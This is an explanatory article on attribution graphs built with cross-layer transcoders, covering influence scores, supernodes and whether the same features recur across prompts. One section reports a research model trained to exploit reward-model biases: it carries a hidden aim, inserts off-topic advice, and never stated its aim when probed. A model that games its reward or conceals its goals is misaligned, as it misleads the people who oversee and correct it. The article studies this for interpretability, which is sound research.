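# Recurring features and hub nodes in attribution graphs built with cross-layer transcoders

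## What is an attribution graph?

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at a particular next token for a particular prompt. Its nodes represent the tokens in the prompt, concepts that were active inside the model as it processed them, and the tokens it was likely to output. Each edge is an arrow with a number that gives the size of one node's direct effect on another. Attribution graphs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what computations trained neural networks carry out.

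Researchers at the AI company Anthropic published the method in March 2025, in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build the graphs and tests them mostly on 18L, a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) later released *circuit-tracer*, a free, open software library for making the graphs. Its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists ready-made components for open models in the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families.

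Each graph covers a single prompt, so one graph alone cannot show whether the mechanisms in it are ones the model uses generally or are specific to that prompt.

### Tokens, layers and features

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and produces new text one token at a time. For each token in the prompt, the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers that starts as a fixed embedding of that token. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running sum is called the residual stream, and it carries the output of early layers to much later ones.

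Each layer has two main parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between token positions. An attention pattern determines how much each position takes from each earlier one, and a separate linear map determines what information is moved. The MLP works on each position separately, passing its vector through a set of neurons. Before each part, the model normalises the vector by dividing it by a measure of its size. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities of the possible next tokens.

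Neurons make poor units for an attribution graph. Most are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron fires for many unrelated concepts, probably because a model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons. Hanna and colleagues also note that neurons often have non-zero activations, so it is hard to tell when one is really in use.

Researchers therefore train a transcoder, an auxiliary network that predicts an MLP's output from the same input. Its units, called features, far outnumber the vector's dimensions (often by a factor of at least 32), and training keeps nearly all of them at zero on any given token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text on which it is most active and the tokens it promotes. These labels are rough; for example, Ameisen and colleagues at first took one feature for "any sum ending in 5", but it was active only on additions of a number ending in 6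 and a number ending in 9.

Some researchers skip the transcoder and trace circuits directly in neurons. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) cites work by Arora and colleagues (2026) that does this. Ameisen and colleagues also expected raw neurons to give useful graphs, but in their comparisons features scored substantially better than neurons on interpretability and reconstruction, even when all weak neuron activations were set to zero.

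### The cross-layer transcoder

The transcoder in the two Anthropic papers is a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Let x(ℓ) be the residual stream at layer ℓ and y(ℓ) the true output of the MLP there. The encoder computes the feature activations:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

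Each row of the matrix W_enc(ℓ) is one feature's encoder vector, the direction in the residual stream to which that feature is sensitive. JumpReLU is a function that returns zero for any input below a threshold and returns the input unchanged above it. The transcoder then reconstructs the MLP output at layer ℓ by adding up what the features of that layer and all earlier layers write to it:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) · a(k), summed over the layers k = 1, …, ℓ

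Here W_dec(k→ℓ) holds the decoder vectors with which features at layer k write to layer ℓ. A feature at layer 3 of an 18-layer model has a separate decoder vector for layer 3 and for each layer above it. A per-layer transcoder (PLT), the simpler and less compute-intensive alternative, keeps only the term k = ℓ. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026), which presents an open library for training CLTs, uses the same equations with constant bias terms added.

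Training minimises the sum of two losses. One penalises poor reconstruction, the other penalises activity:

L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh( c · ‖W_dec,i(ℓ)‖ · a_i(ℓ) )

The second sum runs over every feature i at every layer ℓ, and W_dec,i(ℓ) is that feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. Because the tanh function levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty comes close to a count of active features. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vectors because training could otherwise reduce it by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoders to match. The constant λ sets the penalty's strength, and c sets how soon it levels off.

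The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for 18L had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. The features therefore don't capture a good part of what the MLPs compute, especially in Haiku, the larger model.

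### The local replacement model

With a trained CLT, one can run the model using the CLT's reconstructions in place of the MLP outputs. Ameisen and colleagues call this the replacement model, and it only roughly approximates the original. On test tokens that 18L predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, the replacement model had the same top token about half the time. Small errors in early layers feed into later ones and grow.

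A graph needs something exact, so they rebuild the model afresh for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at every layer and position.
2. Put the transcoder's features in place of the MLP neurons, with the activations they have on this prompt.
3. At every layer and position, subtract the reconstruction from the true MLP output and add the difference back as a constant. If the true output in some dimension is 3.0 and the features supply 2.6, this error term supplies the other 0.4.
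4. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation denominators fixed at their recorded values.

The result is the local replacement model. It matches all the activations and outputs of the original model on the prompt it was built for. Its constants are specific to that prompt, so each new prompt requires a new local replacement model.

The fourth step makes the arithmetic tractable by treating attention patterns and normalisation denominators, which are computed nonlinearly, as constants. The only nonlinearity left is the JumpReLU at each feature, so the calculation between one feature and the next uses only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) apply the same algorithm to per-layer transcoders for the Qwen-3 models and stress that the direct effects are exact, but only given the attention patterns. The graph shows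 what information attention moved from one position to another, but does not explain why attention moved it there.

A replacement model can produce the same output as the original model through different mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere. They treat a graph as a set of hypotheses about the original model. To test them, they suppress a feature in the original model and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

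### Nodes and edges

The graph is a drawing of the local replacement model. It has four types of node:

- A token node stands for the embedding of one token in the prompt.
- A feature node stands for one feature at one token position where it is active. A feature that is active on three tokens gives three nodes.
- An error node stands for the error term at one layer and position.
- An output node stands for a candidate next token. Hanna and colleagues include the most likely tokens until these cover 95% of the probability, or the top ten if that is fewer.

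Edges start at token, feature and error nodes and end at feature and output nodes. Nothing points into a token node or an error node. For a source feature s and a target t, the weight of the edge is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the amount by which the target's pre-activation rises for each unit of that activation. (The pre-activation is the number that goes into the JumpReLU, before the threshold.) To get w(s→t), one adds up every linear route from the decoder vectors of s to the encoder vector of t. A route may run straight along the residual stream, or it may pass through one or more attention heads on the way. Since a cross-layer feature writes at several layers, its edge lumps together everything it writes before the target reads. Routes through a third feature do not count towards the edge. They appear in the graph as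 paths of two or more edges.

Token and error nodes have no activation, so their edge weights use the embedding or error vector in place of activation times decoder. For an output node, Hanna and Ameisen replace the encoder vector with the vector that produces that token's logit, minus the average of such vectors over the vocabulary. An edge into "Austin" therefore measures how much the source node raises the "Austin" logit relative to the average logit.

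The incoming edges of a feature add up to its pre-activation h_t:

h_t = Σ_s A(s→t)

A feature's incoming edges sum to its pre-activation, apart from a constant contributed by any bias terms in the model or transcoder. The residual stream at the feature's layer and position is the sum of the token's embedding, the outputs of earlier features and error terms, and what attention has carried over from other positions. With attention patterns fixed, that last part is also a weighted sum of embeddings, feature outputs and error terms. The encoder takes a dot product with the whole sum, which equals the sum of its dot products with the individual terms. Each of these smaller products is one incoming edge. Without biases, a feature with incoming edges of 5, 4 and −1 has a pre-activation of 8, which is also its activation if the threshold is below 8.

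One backward pass through the model computes all the edges into one target. Hanna and Ameisen report that building a graph takes seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model. They compute incoming edges for at most the 7,500 most influential feature nodes, so even the "full" graph is incomplete on long prompts.

### Supernodes

An attribution graph has roughly a hundred active features at each position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Researchers prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output, which affects any count of connections. Hundreds of nodes typically remain, so researchers group them by hand into supernodes to fit the graph on a page.

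In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", each for a different mix of letter case and context. Only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers group them into one box. The grouping depends on the prompt and on the claim the researcher wants to illustrate. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, by decoder vectors and by the graph's own connections, but found no automated method that covered all the groupings they needed.

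The small graph below is based on a second example, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues drew, the "Dallas" features lead to a "Texas" supernode, the "capital" features lead to "say a capital", and both branches lead to "say Austin". A feature labelled "say X" is an output feature, which promotes a particular token or group of tokens. The graph also has a shortcut alongside the two-step route. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features in the real model, the "Texas" features weakened while "say a capital" barely changed. When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

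### Measuring influence

An edge shows only a direct effect, and a node can matter a great deal through intermediaries. To capture this, Ameisen and colleagues first drop the signs of all the edge weights and then divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they sum to 1. The edges of 5, 4 and −1 become shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The table of all these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source, is the matrix A. (They use the same letter for the raw edge weights. Here A without an arrow always means the matrix of shares.)

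Multiplying A by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths, where the strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. A³ does the same for three steps, and so on. The influence matrix B adds up paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The sum always comes to an end, because edges only run forwards through the model and no path can go round in a circle. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the output's row of B. If there are several output nodes, one averages their rows, weighted by the probability of each token.

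The following toy version of the Dallas graph, with invented numbers, shows the calculation. It has two token nodes, three features, one output, and a single node R that stands for all the error terms.

| Node | Incoming shares | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output "Austin" | F3 0.5, F1 0.2, F2 0.2, R 0.1 | – |
| F3 "say Austin" | F1 0.5, F2 0.4, R 0.1 | 0.50 |
| F1 "Texas" | Dallas 0.8, R 0.2 | 0.45 |
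| F2 "say a capital" | capital 0.7, R 0.3 | 0.40 |
| Token "Dallas" | none | 0.36 |
| Token "capital" | none | 0.28 |
| Error R | none | 0.36 |

F3's only path to the output is a direct edge of 0.5, so its influence is 0.5. F1 has a direct edge of 0.2 and a path through F3 worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, for a total of 0.45. F2's influence is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40. The token "Dallas" has no direct edge to the output. It has a two-step path through F1 (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, an entry in A²) and a three-step path through F1 and F3 (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20, an entry in A³), so its influence is 0.36. The influence of "capital" is 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.28. R has edges to all three features and the output. Its influence is 0.1 directly, 0.05 through F3, 0.09 through F1 and 0.12 through F2, for a total of 0.36.

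The column adds up to more than 1 because the same influence counts at every node it passes through. The values for the three nodes without inputs add up to 1 (0.36 + 0.28 + 0.36) because every path starts at one of them.

Because influence ignores signs, a node that pushes "Austin" up along one path and down by the same amount along another scores as influential despite having no net effect. Influence still helps predict what happens when a feature is removed. When Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time on a sample of 20 prompts, influence predicted how far the model's output shifted better than the direct edge to the output did, and both did better than the feature's activation. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence in the graph and the effect of removing the earlier feature was 0.72.

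### How much of the computation the graph covers

Researchers report two scores for a graph, both of which compare features with errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. In the toy graph, this score is 0.36 + 0.28 = 0.64.

The completeness score works node by node. For each node one takes the share of its inputs that does not come from errors, and then averages these shares, giving each node a weight equal to its influence. The output counts with weight 1. Counting only the nodes that have inputs, the toy graph gives

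(0.9 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.40) / (1 + 0.50 + 0.45 + 0.40) = 1.99 / 2.35 ≈ 0.85

Counting the tokens and R as well, which have no inputs and therefore no error inputs, would give the same graph a score of 0.89. It is useful to check whether a published score includes such nodes.

Completeness is usually well above the replacement score because it counts each step separately, whereas the replacement score counts a path only if it runs through features all the way back to a token. In the toy graph, no node takes more than 30% of its input from R, but R accounts for 36% of the influence on the output because it contributes a little at every step. Real graphs show the same gap. For one prompt from a patent text, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with their 10-million-feature CLT. Draye and colleagues report about 0.95 and 0.8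 for CLTs on two small open models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

The names of these scores can mislead because Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can make and annotate these graphs, also applies the scores to the part of a graph that a user has picked out and grouped. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines both scores in terms of grouped features, so an ungrouped feature counts against the score much as an error would. Scores calculated this way are not comparable with those for a whole graph.

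### From one graph to many

The Oakland prompt gives a graph of the same shape as the Dallas one, with "California" in place of "Texas" and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". The similarity is suggestive, but researchers drew the boxes and chose the labels, and two boxes with the same label may contain different features. In the toy graph, which node looks central depends on whether one measures influence or counts outgoing edges. F3 has the most influence but only one outgoing edge, while R, the node that nobody can interpret, has the most outgoing edges.

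With attribution graphs for many prompts, we can ask two questions about the model. Do the same features recur across prompts, and do a few nodes have most of the connections?

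## Which kinds of features appear in many graphs?

After studying many graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues listed the components they kept seeing. The list doesn't include how many graphs contain each component, and most entries describe a kind of feature rather than one particular feature.

### Input, abstract and output features

In most graphs, paths start at input features, which respond to particular tokens or other low-level properties of the text, pass through features for more abstract concepts, and end at output features. In one prompt, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and the model has to pick one more symptom to ask about. Features for the pregnancy and the symptoms activate features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication that the prompt never mentions. These activate features for other signs of preeclampsia,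 and the model answers "visual disturbances". When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's top answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of its second diagnosis, gallbladder and bile duct disorders.

Some of this ordering follows from how the graphs are built. Paths run from tokens to an output, so one would expect token-like features near the start and "say X" features near the end. Finding abstract features in the middle is more informative.

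A feature can also appear in different graphs for different reasons. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph fires on text about law and government in Texas. Only the Texas part matters for naming the capital, but the legal part might matter more in a prompt about a Texas court.

### New lines and punctuation

Haiku often stores important information on new-line tokens, periods and other delimiters. When it writes a rhyming couplet, planning features for possible rhymes are active on the new-line token before the second line. When a user makes a dangerous request, "harmful request" features often fire on the new-line tokens between the request and the Assistant's reply. Earlier studies of other models found sentiment stored on commas and the date of a news headline stored on the period after the headline.

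In these examples, the location recurs, but the features there depend on the text. Counting nodes by token would show newline tokens in many graphs, even if the graphs shared no features.

### Default circuits

Some features seem to be on unless something switches them off. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and says it has no record of him. In the graph, "can't answer" features promote the apology. They get direct input from features that fire broadly on Human/Assistant prompts (text laid out as a conversation between a user and an AI assistant). They also get input from "unknown name" features, which a general feature for first names helps to activate. Lindsey and colleagues infer that the model treats questions as unanswerable and names as unfamiliar by default.

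Asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball". Features for Jordan activate "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group, leaving every feature in that group inactive or weaker than on the Batkin prompt. Switching on the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, but activating "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt did not produce a refusal. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activations, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

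Some of the same individual features appear in prompts about both sport and academic papers. When Haiku wrongly credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a well-known paper on image classification, several "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt are weakly active. Suppressing them far enough makes the model decline to answer.

### Confidence-lowering features and "boring" features

In late layers, Lindsey and colleagues often found features that activate just before a particular token and suppress it. One suppresses "Austin" where it is the likely next token. Another suppresses "rabbit" but promotes the fragments "ra" and "bit". The researchers suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but don't know why they are so common or why they are prominent only in late layers. Because the influence score ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, a feature like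 this can rank as high as one that promotes the answer.

The researchers call a large share of the active features and edges on a typical prompt "boring". On an addition problem, many features only indicate that the text is about numbers, and many others raise the probability of any number at all. The model needs both to answer with a number, but neither determines which number it gives. Boring features are the most likely to recur across similar prompts, because every addition problem is about numbers.

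Lindsey and colleagues came closest to a systematic count in their work on refusals. They built graphs for 200 harmful prompts from the Sorry-Bench dataset and ranked features by average influence. Several dozen were consistently influential when the model refused. Some represent specific dangers, such as backdoors in hacking, and fire mostly on ordinary documents. These feed more general features that fire on many kinds of harmful request, typically in Human/Assistant text. Because all 200 prompts were harmful, the ranking alone cannot distinguish refusal features from features that would be influential in any conversation. The result also depends on the transcoder's training data, since transcoders trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features.

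### A feature active in every conversation

The clearest case of one feature recurring throughout the graphs comes from a different model, which Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. Its training data included documents about a fictional study that listed such biases, including a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.

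Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model, using pretraining data that included the fictional documents but no Human/Assistant conversations. They found a feature that, in pretraining text, fires almost only where the text mentions the study or its biases. They then wrote 100 short questions and statements and ran each one with and without the Human/Assistant format. The feature fired on all 100 with the format and on one without it. The exception was a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, which touches on one of the biases. Five other features that seemed related to the biases showed a similar pattern:

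| Feature | Active with Human/Assistant format | Active without it |
|---|---|---|
| Main bias feature | 100% | 1% |
| Related feature 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Related feature 2 | 19% | 1% |
| Related feature 3 | 68% | 0% |
| Related feature 4 | 92% | 0% |
| Related feature 5 | 100% | 3% |

These are activation rates. A feature can be active in every conversation and still have too little influence to survive pruning in most of the graphs. The evidence for influence consists of three graphs, each for a response that showed one of the biases.

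In the first, the model writes a one-line poem and then starts a second rhyme about having written it. The bias features get most of their input from features for Human/Assistant prompts and for AI. Together with poetry features, they activate features for adding something to a finished text. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of the second rhyme from about 48% to about 12%.

The second graph covers a list of law schools, after which the model abruptly changes the subject. In 42% of 50 sampled continuations, the model told the user to call 9-1-1 if they witnessed a crime, and in 56% it encouraged them to vote. Suppressing the bias features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.

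The third graph shows why the model named chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. The path through the bias features is weak, and ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, contribute more to "chocolate". Lindsey and colleagues think training also taught the model to recommend chocolate in recipes directly. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

Outside researchers could now try to repeat the activation test, because Sheshadri and colleagues have made an open rebuild of the model, based on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes this rebuild and tests what the model reports about itself. With an added component trained to elicit these reports, the model disclosed 16 of its 52 implanted behaviours but never stated its underlying aim of getting high scores from reward models.

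### Common in graphs, or common everywhere?

The control prompts show that the Human/Assistant format activates the bias feature. A feature that only detected the format would give the same result of 100 against about 0. Unlike a format detector, though, the bias feature also fires on discussions of the biases in documents, and suppressing it and related features changes biased behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues think fine-tuning tied the concept to the Assistant character. Running the same 100 prompts through the model as it was before fine-tuning would test that directly.

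A feature can also appear in many graphs because it fires often in general. In the Haiku transcoder, where about 235 of 30 million features are active per token, the average feature fires on roughly one token in 128,000. On a 20-token prompt, it has about a 1 in 6,400 chance of appearing. Almost any feature that appears in several graphs will therefore seem unusually common compared with the average feature.

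But firing rates vary enormously. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies features that are active on more than 10%, or even 50%, of tokens. These features come from sparse autoencoders, which are related to transcoders but reconstruct a model's activations at one point instead of predicting an MLP's output. The paper argues that such features reflect real computations in the model. Even if they do, their recurrence would not be informative. If tokens were independent, a feature that fires on 10% of them would be active somewhere in 88% of 20-token prompts, whatever the prompts were about.

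*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) gives direct evidence that frequent features make up much of attribution graphs. It covers 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and focuses on "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. These fire more than ten times as often as other features on average. They are a small part of the dictionary, but in the last third of the layers they make up at least 40% of graph nodes for every transcoder except one, where the figure is about 38%. Pruning by influence barely changes their share, which stays between 56% and 61% in Gemma 3 4B. A feature with a high base rate can therefore be expected to appear often, but that is no reason to dismiss it, since many neuron features matter to the computation.

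The comparison that is needed sets a feature's frequency in graphs against its frequency on ordinary text. It takes three numbers:

- G is the share of task prompts whose pruned graph contains the feature.
- A is the share of task prompts on which the feature is active.
- T is the share of ordinary texts of similar length on which the feature is active.

The ratio G/T is the product of two others. A/T measures how specific the feature is to the task, and G/A measures how often it survives pruning when it is active. Suppose we have a set of prompts about state capitals and two features, with invented numbers:

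| Feature | G | A | T | A/T | G/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on "is" | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Fires on capital cities | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | 70 |

The "is" feature appears in more graphs, but the capital-city feature tells us much more about how the model handles this kind of prompt.

The ratio A/T can depend heavily on which ordinary text is used to measure T. For the reward-model bias feature, A is 1.00. T is 0.01 on the plain questions, which gives a ratio of 100. On other Human/Assistant conversations, T would be close to 1, and so would the ratio. Both ratios are correct, because the feature is highly specific to conversations in general but not to any particular kind.

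Another approach is to look for features that respond when the content of a prompt changes. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) presents a method based on editing facts, which scores features by how much they move. To reduce the noise from any one prompt, it keeps the fact fixed, varies the wording over m prompts and combines the scores as

S_i = ( (1/m) Σ_p Φ_i(p)^ρ )^(1/ρ)

where Φ_i(p) is the score of feature i on wording p, scaled by the median for that prompt. Setting ρ to ½ rewards features that recur across wordings, and setting it to 2 rewards features that move strongly on any one of them. With four wordings, a feature that scores 1 on each gets 1 either way. A feature that scores 4 on one wording and 0 on the rest gets 0.25 with ρ = ½ and 2 with ρ = 2. A feature that fires equally whatever the fact is should score low on both, which removes much of the base-rate problem.

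### How researchers chose the published graphs

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and the researchers call these cases a biased sample, shaped by the limits of their tools. The cases show that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts, but they don't establish how common a component is across all prompts, because the graphs for the other three quarters might contain different components or mostly error nodes.

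The researchers also put the published graphs through an extra pruning step, in which they tagged nodes of interest to keep them in. This makes the graphs easier to explore, but it would bias a count of recurring features towards those the researchers already considered important.

Automated analysis still involves selection. Patel, Zhang and Hu (*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, 2026) built 1,000 graphs of Gemma-2-2B from Wikipedia snippets, after filtering out prompts where the next token was a stop word or too predictable. A language model rated how interesting the graphs were, and the researchers looked at the top ten and presented two.

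### Results on open models

*The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues from five organisations, reviewed the first replications. Several groups had rebuilt the method for small open models and reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs generally made sense, although some parts were uninterpretable, and the behaviours were often less "exciting" than Haiku's. The review lists merging graphs from many prompts as an open problem.

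*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) provides the most detailed support for the catalogue. Birardi and Paulo used a cross-layer transcoder to build graphs of Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts about state capitals, books, products and paintings. They then measured each feature's activity on a few extra prompts and used fixed rules to assign it one of four roles. Three roles roughly match the input, abstract and output features in Haiku. The fourth covers "relationship" features, which are active across much of a prompt. One of them fires on nearly every word of some prompts about capital cities.

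The four roles covered the vast majority of features in Birardi and Paulo's pilot work. This does not independently confirm the roles, because they took them from Anthropic's case studies and extended them, and they allow the "say X" label only from layer 7 upwards. When they clustered about 8,000 features without using the labels, the best number of groups was 8, 10 or 13, depending on the method.

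They also measured the influence of "scaffold" features, which are close to the "boring" part of a graph. A feature is scaffold if it appears in two graphs from the same domain with the same label. These features usually respond to words such as "is", to prepositions or to the words that set the task. Scaffold features carried 53% of total influence for state capitals, 42% for products, 36% for paintings and 25% for books. For state capitals, their share was 75% in early layers and 16% in late ones. Prompts within a domain share a template and differ mainly in one name, so the repeated wording probably explains much of the early overlap.

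Influence alone does not separate the boring features from the rest. Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model name the founder of Facebook when asked about other companies. This sometimes worked when they amplified all 67 features in the relevant groups, but never when they amplified only the ten most influential features or fewer. They concluded that the top features were the "loudest" but not the most informative. In the Dallas graph, however, about 90% of the 21 most influential features belonged to meaningful groups such as "Texas" or "say Austin".

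Labelled diagrams leave out most of these features. Patel and colleagues told their language model to avoid making supernodes for stop words and punctuation. On 15 graphs with roughly 585 features each after pruning, it grouped 208 features on average, while human annotators had grouped 34. Many of the ungrouped features may be relevant, but a count of recurring features based on the diagrams would miss them along with the uninteresting ones.

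The catalogue of recurring features also depends on the choice to trace each graph back from the next token. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built graphs that explain the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity in the model's activations. On the same prompts, these graphs shared a core of features with next-token graphs, but each kind also had many features of its own. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features found only in the toxicity-probe graphs cut the probe's score from about 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Removing those found only in the next-token graphs changed the token every time and left the score almost the same. A feature that recurs whenever the model detects toxic text could therefore be missing from every next-token graph.

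## Do the same output and planning features recur, or only the same roles?

A label such as "say Austin" can appear in many graphs either because the same feature is active each time or because different features play the same role on different prompts. Researchers have come closest to distinguishing these possibilities for output features and for planning features, which represent a word the model will write later.

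### The "during" test

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a true "say during" feature would be. Each feature fired on only some of the prompts, and features seemed to become less general as the cross-layer transcoder grew.

The test measured feature activity, so its result also applies to pruned graphs. An inactive feature has no node, so a feature that is inactive on even one of the twelve prompts cannot appear in all twelve graphs, regardless of how lightly they are pruned. But the test covered only one word in one model, and it required activity on all twelve prompts, so a feature active on eleven would have failed.

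Ameisen and colleagues present the result as an example of feature splitting, in which a transcoder learns several narrow features in place of one general one. The sparsity penalty favors splitting because it can reduce the number of features active at once. For example, when the model is about to write "during" in a medical text, a small transcoder might use two features, one for "during" and one for medicine. A larger transcoder has room for a single feature for "during" in medical texts, so it can use one active feature instead of two. It might also learn features for "during" in texts about history and sport.

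Feature splitting can change the count of recurring features even if the language model stays the same. In an invented example, a small CLT has one "say during" feature, active on all twelve prompts, and a larger CLT has three, active on five, four and three of them. The most common feature then covers 42% of the prompts instead of 100%, although one of the three still fills the role on every prompt.

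A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that belong to a more general one, and the general feature does not activate on them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". A general "say during" feature could have similar gaps if, for instance, a separate feature handled "during the war". With absorption, one feature would cover most of the prompts, while with splitting, several features would each cover a small share. Either could explain why no feature covered all twelve.

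The narrow features may also reflect real differences inside the model, which may output "during" for several distinct reasons. The link with CLT size suggests that the transcoder is at least partly responsible. A smaller CLT might give more general features, but it would capture less of the model's computation.

Some features in Haiku's CLT recur across very different texts. One is the feature, at first mislabelled, for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found it active on sums and in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to work out the minute at which a measurement ended. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model predicts the year 1995 from the volume number and the journal's founding date. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted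 year changed to 1998. This feature is an intermediate feature, not an output feature. Its recurrence shows that the "during" result doesn't apply to every feature in the dictionary, but one example can't show that intermediate features are generally less prone to splitting.

### What supernodes restore, and what they cost

A supernode containing all the "say during" features is active on all twelve prompts. Grouping them is as reasonable for explaining a single graph as grouping the three "Digital" features in the acronym example.

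Supernodes are less satisfactory for counting recurrence, because the researcher decides which features to group together. A supernode for "say a preposition of time" would recur more often than one for "say during", which would recur more often than one for "say during in a medical text". Ameisen and colleagues grouped features sometimes by the contexts in which they fire, sometimes by the tokens they promote and sometimes by their edges. They also included features with several unrelated meanings if one of them fitted. Their "Michael Jordan" supernode, for example, includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan.

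They acknowledge that grouping by hand probably loses information and makes it hard to study how well a mechanism generalises, since different members of a group may be active on different prompts. One remedy would be to decide which features belong to each group before looking at the graphs, then report both the share of prompts on which any member is active and the share on which the most common member is active. In the invented example, these are 100% and 42%. A large gap means the role recurs much more often than any single feature.

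### How automatic labelling handles "say X"

Labelling features with a language model makes the procedure repeatable, but someone still has to decide what counts as the same role. Patel and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini five text excerpts on which a feature was active, and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses. They told the model to distinguish a feature for a concept from a feature that signals the concept is about to appear. If the feature fires on content words, the label should normally name the concept. If it fires on words such as "the" or "of", and X consistently follows, the label should be "say X". In unclear cases the model was to leave out "say", which the instructions describe as the stronger claim.

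These criteria don't always agree, though the labels in both of these examples are sensible. One sample feature fires on the names of US states, which are content words, but it was labeled "say governor" mainly because the tokens it promotes are nearly all forms of "governor". Another fires on prepositions and articles that come before place names, and its label, "say capital city", is based partly on where it fires.

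GPT-5 mini then groups the labelled features into supernodes. Patel and colleagues told it never to mix "say X" features with features for X itself. They also banned supernodes for stop words, including "say X" groups such as "say 'of'" and "say a preposition". "During" is a preposition, so features like those in the "during" test would normally be left ungrouped. A count based on these supernodes would miss the role entirely, though a count of individual features might find parts of it.

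The opposite error, in which distinct features look the same, is harder to catch. The labels are at most five words long, and the instructions favour merging two groups of the same type if keeping them apart doesn't help explain the prompt. GPT-5 mini also receives the prompt and the model's top predictions, so the same feature could get different labels in different graphs.

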